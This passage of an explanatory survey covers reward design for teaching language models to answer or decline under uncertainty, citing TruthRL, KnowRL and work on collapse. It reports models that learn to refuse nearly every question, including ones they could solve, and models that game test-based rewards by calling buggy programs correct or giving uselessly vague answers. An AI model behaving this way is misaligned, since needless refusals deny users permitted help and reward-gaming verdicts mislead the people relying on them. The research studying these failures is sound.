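The harmonic mean stays low if either quantity is low, so extremely brief answers and padded answers both score poorly. With this reward, the judge preferred the trained model's medical answers 68.0% of the time. The answers covered about as many points as before but were much shorter. On a separate health benchmark, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

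The credit rule could undervalue an explanation that needs four sentences, since each would get only a quarter of a unit. Ryu and colleagues reduce this risk by setting the threshold separately for each answer. The list is a harder requirement to meet, because a person or model has to know what a good answer contains before training starts. A true and useful point that isn't on the list counts as padding.

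### When is an answer worth the risk?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

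They propose subtracting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above some probability t, the designer sets c/(1 + c) = t, which gives a penalty of

c = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 95% |
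|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With t = 0.5, a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With t = 0.9, one error cancels nine right answers, so a model that is 60% sure should decline.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error does, which varies from one use to another. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state its own threshold so that the model can adapt to it. Without a stated threshold, the model will be too bold for some uses and too cautious for others. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators test whether the model declines when it should, without asking it for a probability.

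A single confidence threshold gives a model little reason to improve an answer if its confidence will stay on the same side of the threshold. At t = 0.9, a model that is 50% sure declines and earns nothing, and it would do the same if more work made it 80% sure. The V-shaped rule for paying forecasters has the same problem.

Averaging over all thresholds removes the gap. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which leaves the threshold at t. The model states a confidence q, and the answer counts as given if q is at least t. With t spread evenly from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

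q + ∫(2t − 1)dt, from q to 1 = 2q − q²

and a wrong one earns −q². Both equal y − (q − y)², which is exactly the RLCR reward. Training a model to state its confidence is therefore the same as training it to decline correctly at every threshold at once.

A penalty for errors also makes vague answers more attractive, even if the reward favours specific ones. The next table shows this for the earlier example of a model that was 60% sure of a birth year, with the reward halving at each level.

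| Answer | Chance of being right | Reward if right | Expected, no penalty | Expected, penalty 1 | Expected, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| Year | 60% | 0.5 | **0.30** | −0.10 | −3.30 |
| Decade | 95% | 0.25 | 0.24 | **0.19** | −0.21 |
| Century | 99.9% | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.12** |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best answer gets vaguer as the penalty grows. At a penalty of 9, the model names the century instead of declining to answer, because naming the century earns 0.12 even though anyone could have guessed it. If the designer gave such obvious answers no reward, declining would be the best choice.

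### Learning to say "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. It compared this with a reward that gives −1 for anything other than a right answer, including declining. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results available to the model.

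| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Declining counts as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Declining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When declining counted as wrong, the model almost stopped declining. A second model, for which declining earned 0, had a share of right answers 3.7 points lower and a share of wrong answers 20.1 points lower. This suggests that the first model was right on only about 16% of the extra questions the second declined, well below the 50% threshold, so most of those refusals were justified. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, the model trained to decline did so 84.5% of the time, while some others answered nearly all of them wrong.

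Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If declining earns a, answering is worthwhile when 2p − 1 is greater than a, so p must exceed (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% lowered right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. The model would therefore have been right on about 63% of the questions it newly declined, which falls between the two thresholds, as the rule predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining gives the best balance. But they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the reward used to train that version, so it had an advantage. Someone more concerned about errors could reasonably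 prefer the last row.

Teaching refusals by example worked less well. The researchers found questions that the model never got right in 256 attempts and trained it to imitate the answer "I don't know" on them. One such model declined 91% of school mathematics problems and got 2% right, while the original model had got 83% right. The model trained with a reward of 0 for declining got 85% right and declined 3%.

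Reporting accuracy only on the questions a model attempts hides this kind of failure. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5% because the model declined more often. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%.

### Collapse into refusal

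Penalizing wrong answers in training can also lead the model to decline every question. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when this happens by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. If it had to treat all problems alike, answering and declining would earn the same average reward at λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

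| Penalty for an error | Accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

With the largest penalty, the model learned to decline every problem, even those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It would have earned more reward by answering only those, but it didn't learn which problems to decline.

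The size of the penalty makes the model likely to end up declining every question. In group-relative training, a problem that the model always solves pushes it towards answering with a strength of 1, the difference in reward between a right answer and a refusal. A problem that it never solves pushes it towards declining with a strength of 9.4. If the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart well, each push affects its behaviour on both, and it learns to decline both because the push towards declining is stronger. Every sampled response to a question is then "I don't know", and the model can't recover because identical responses give it no training signal.

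With a penalty of 2.9, the model avoided the collapse that might have been expected because it started below the accuracy it needed. Training raised its accuracy past 75% within 40 steps, before it had stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between getting better at the task and giving up on it. This may explain the earlier finding in *Honesty over Accuracy* that a model can decline too often for a while under one penalty and decline everything under a harsher one.

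The collapse also depends on details of the training. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, rewards a right answer with 2, an admission of ignorance with 1 and a wrong answer with −1, which puts the threshold for answering at a two-thirds chance of being right. It worked when they first trained the model on prepared examples. When they skipped that step or used the learning rate in the published code, every run ended in constant refusal.

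### Collapse into bluffing

A refusal is safe because it gets the same reward whatever the truth is. Some answers are safe for the same reason. Suppose a model has to say whether a computer program is correct. If it says the program has a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, and a test can check this. But passing a few tests doesn't prove a program correct, so if the reward is based on tests, the model also gets it for answering "correct" when the program has bugs that the tests miss.

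Bottman and Oblomkov built a simplified version of this situation. The answer "correct" always earned a reward of b. The answer "buggy" earned r if the model's example made the program fail, and nothing otherwise. If the model finds a valid example for a buggy program with probability p, answering "buggy" earns more on average when pr is greater than b. One of their models started with p = 0.735 and recognized 66% of the buggy programs. They set b at 0.3 and varied r, with one run for each value.

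| Value of pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

When the ratio was just below 1, the model learned to call every program correct. At 3, it called more than half of the correct programs buggy. The best setting was in between, because a reward that changes the model's verdicts on buggy programs also affects its verdicts on correct ones.

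In similar experiments with logic puzzles, a ratio slightly below 1 didn't always lead to bluffing. At 0.95, all four runs recovered when the reward depended on a check of each attempted proof. When attempts were instead rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, all four runs collapsed. Only the reward based on checking encouraged better proofs, and as the proofs improved, honest answers eventually earned more reward than bluffs.

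The models that collapsed on these puzzles still contained the information missing from their verdicts. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. When they applied it unchanged to the collapsed models, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, even though the models gave the same verdict almost every time.

They suggest starting with a generous reward for honest attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, models that first trained with a reward for valid proofs only were still 78% to 82% honest after another 160 steps at a less generous setting. Models trained at that setting from the start ended at 20% to 47%. These experiments used small models and few runs, but the schedule depends on the model's current success rate, which is easy to measure before and during training.
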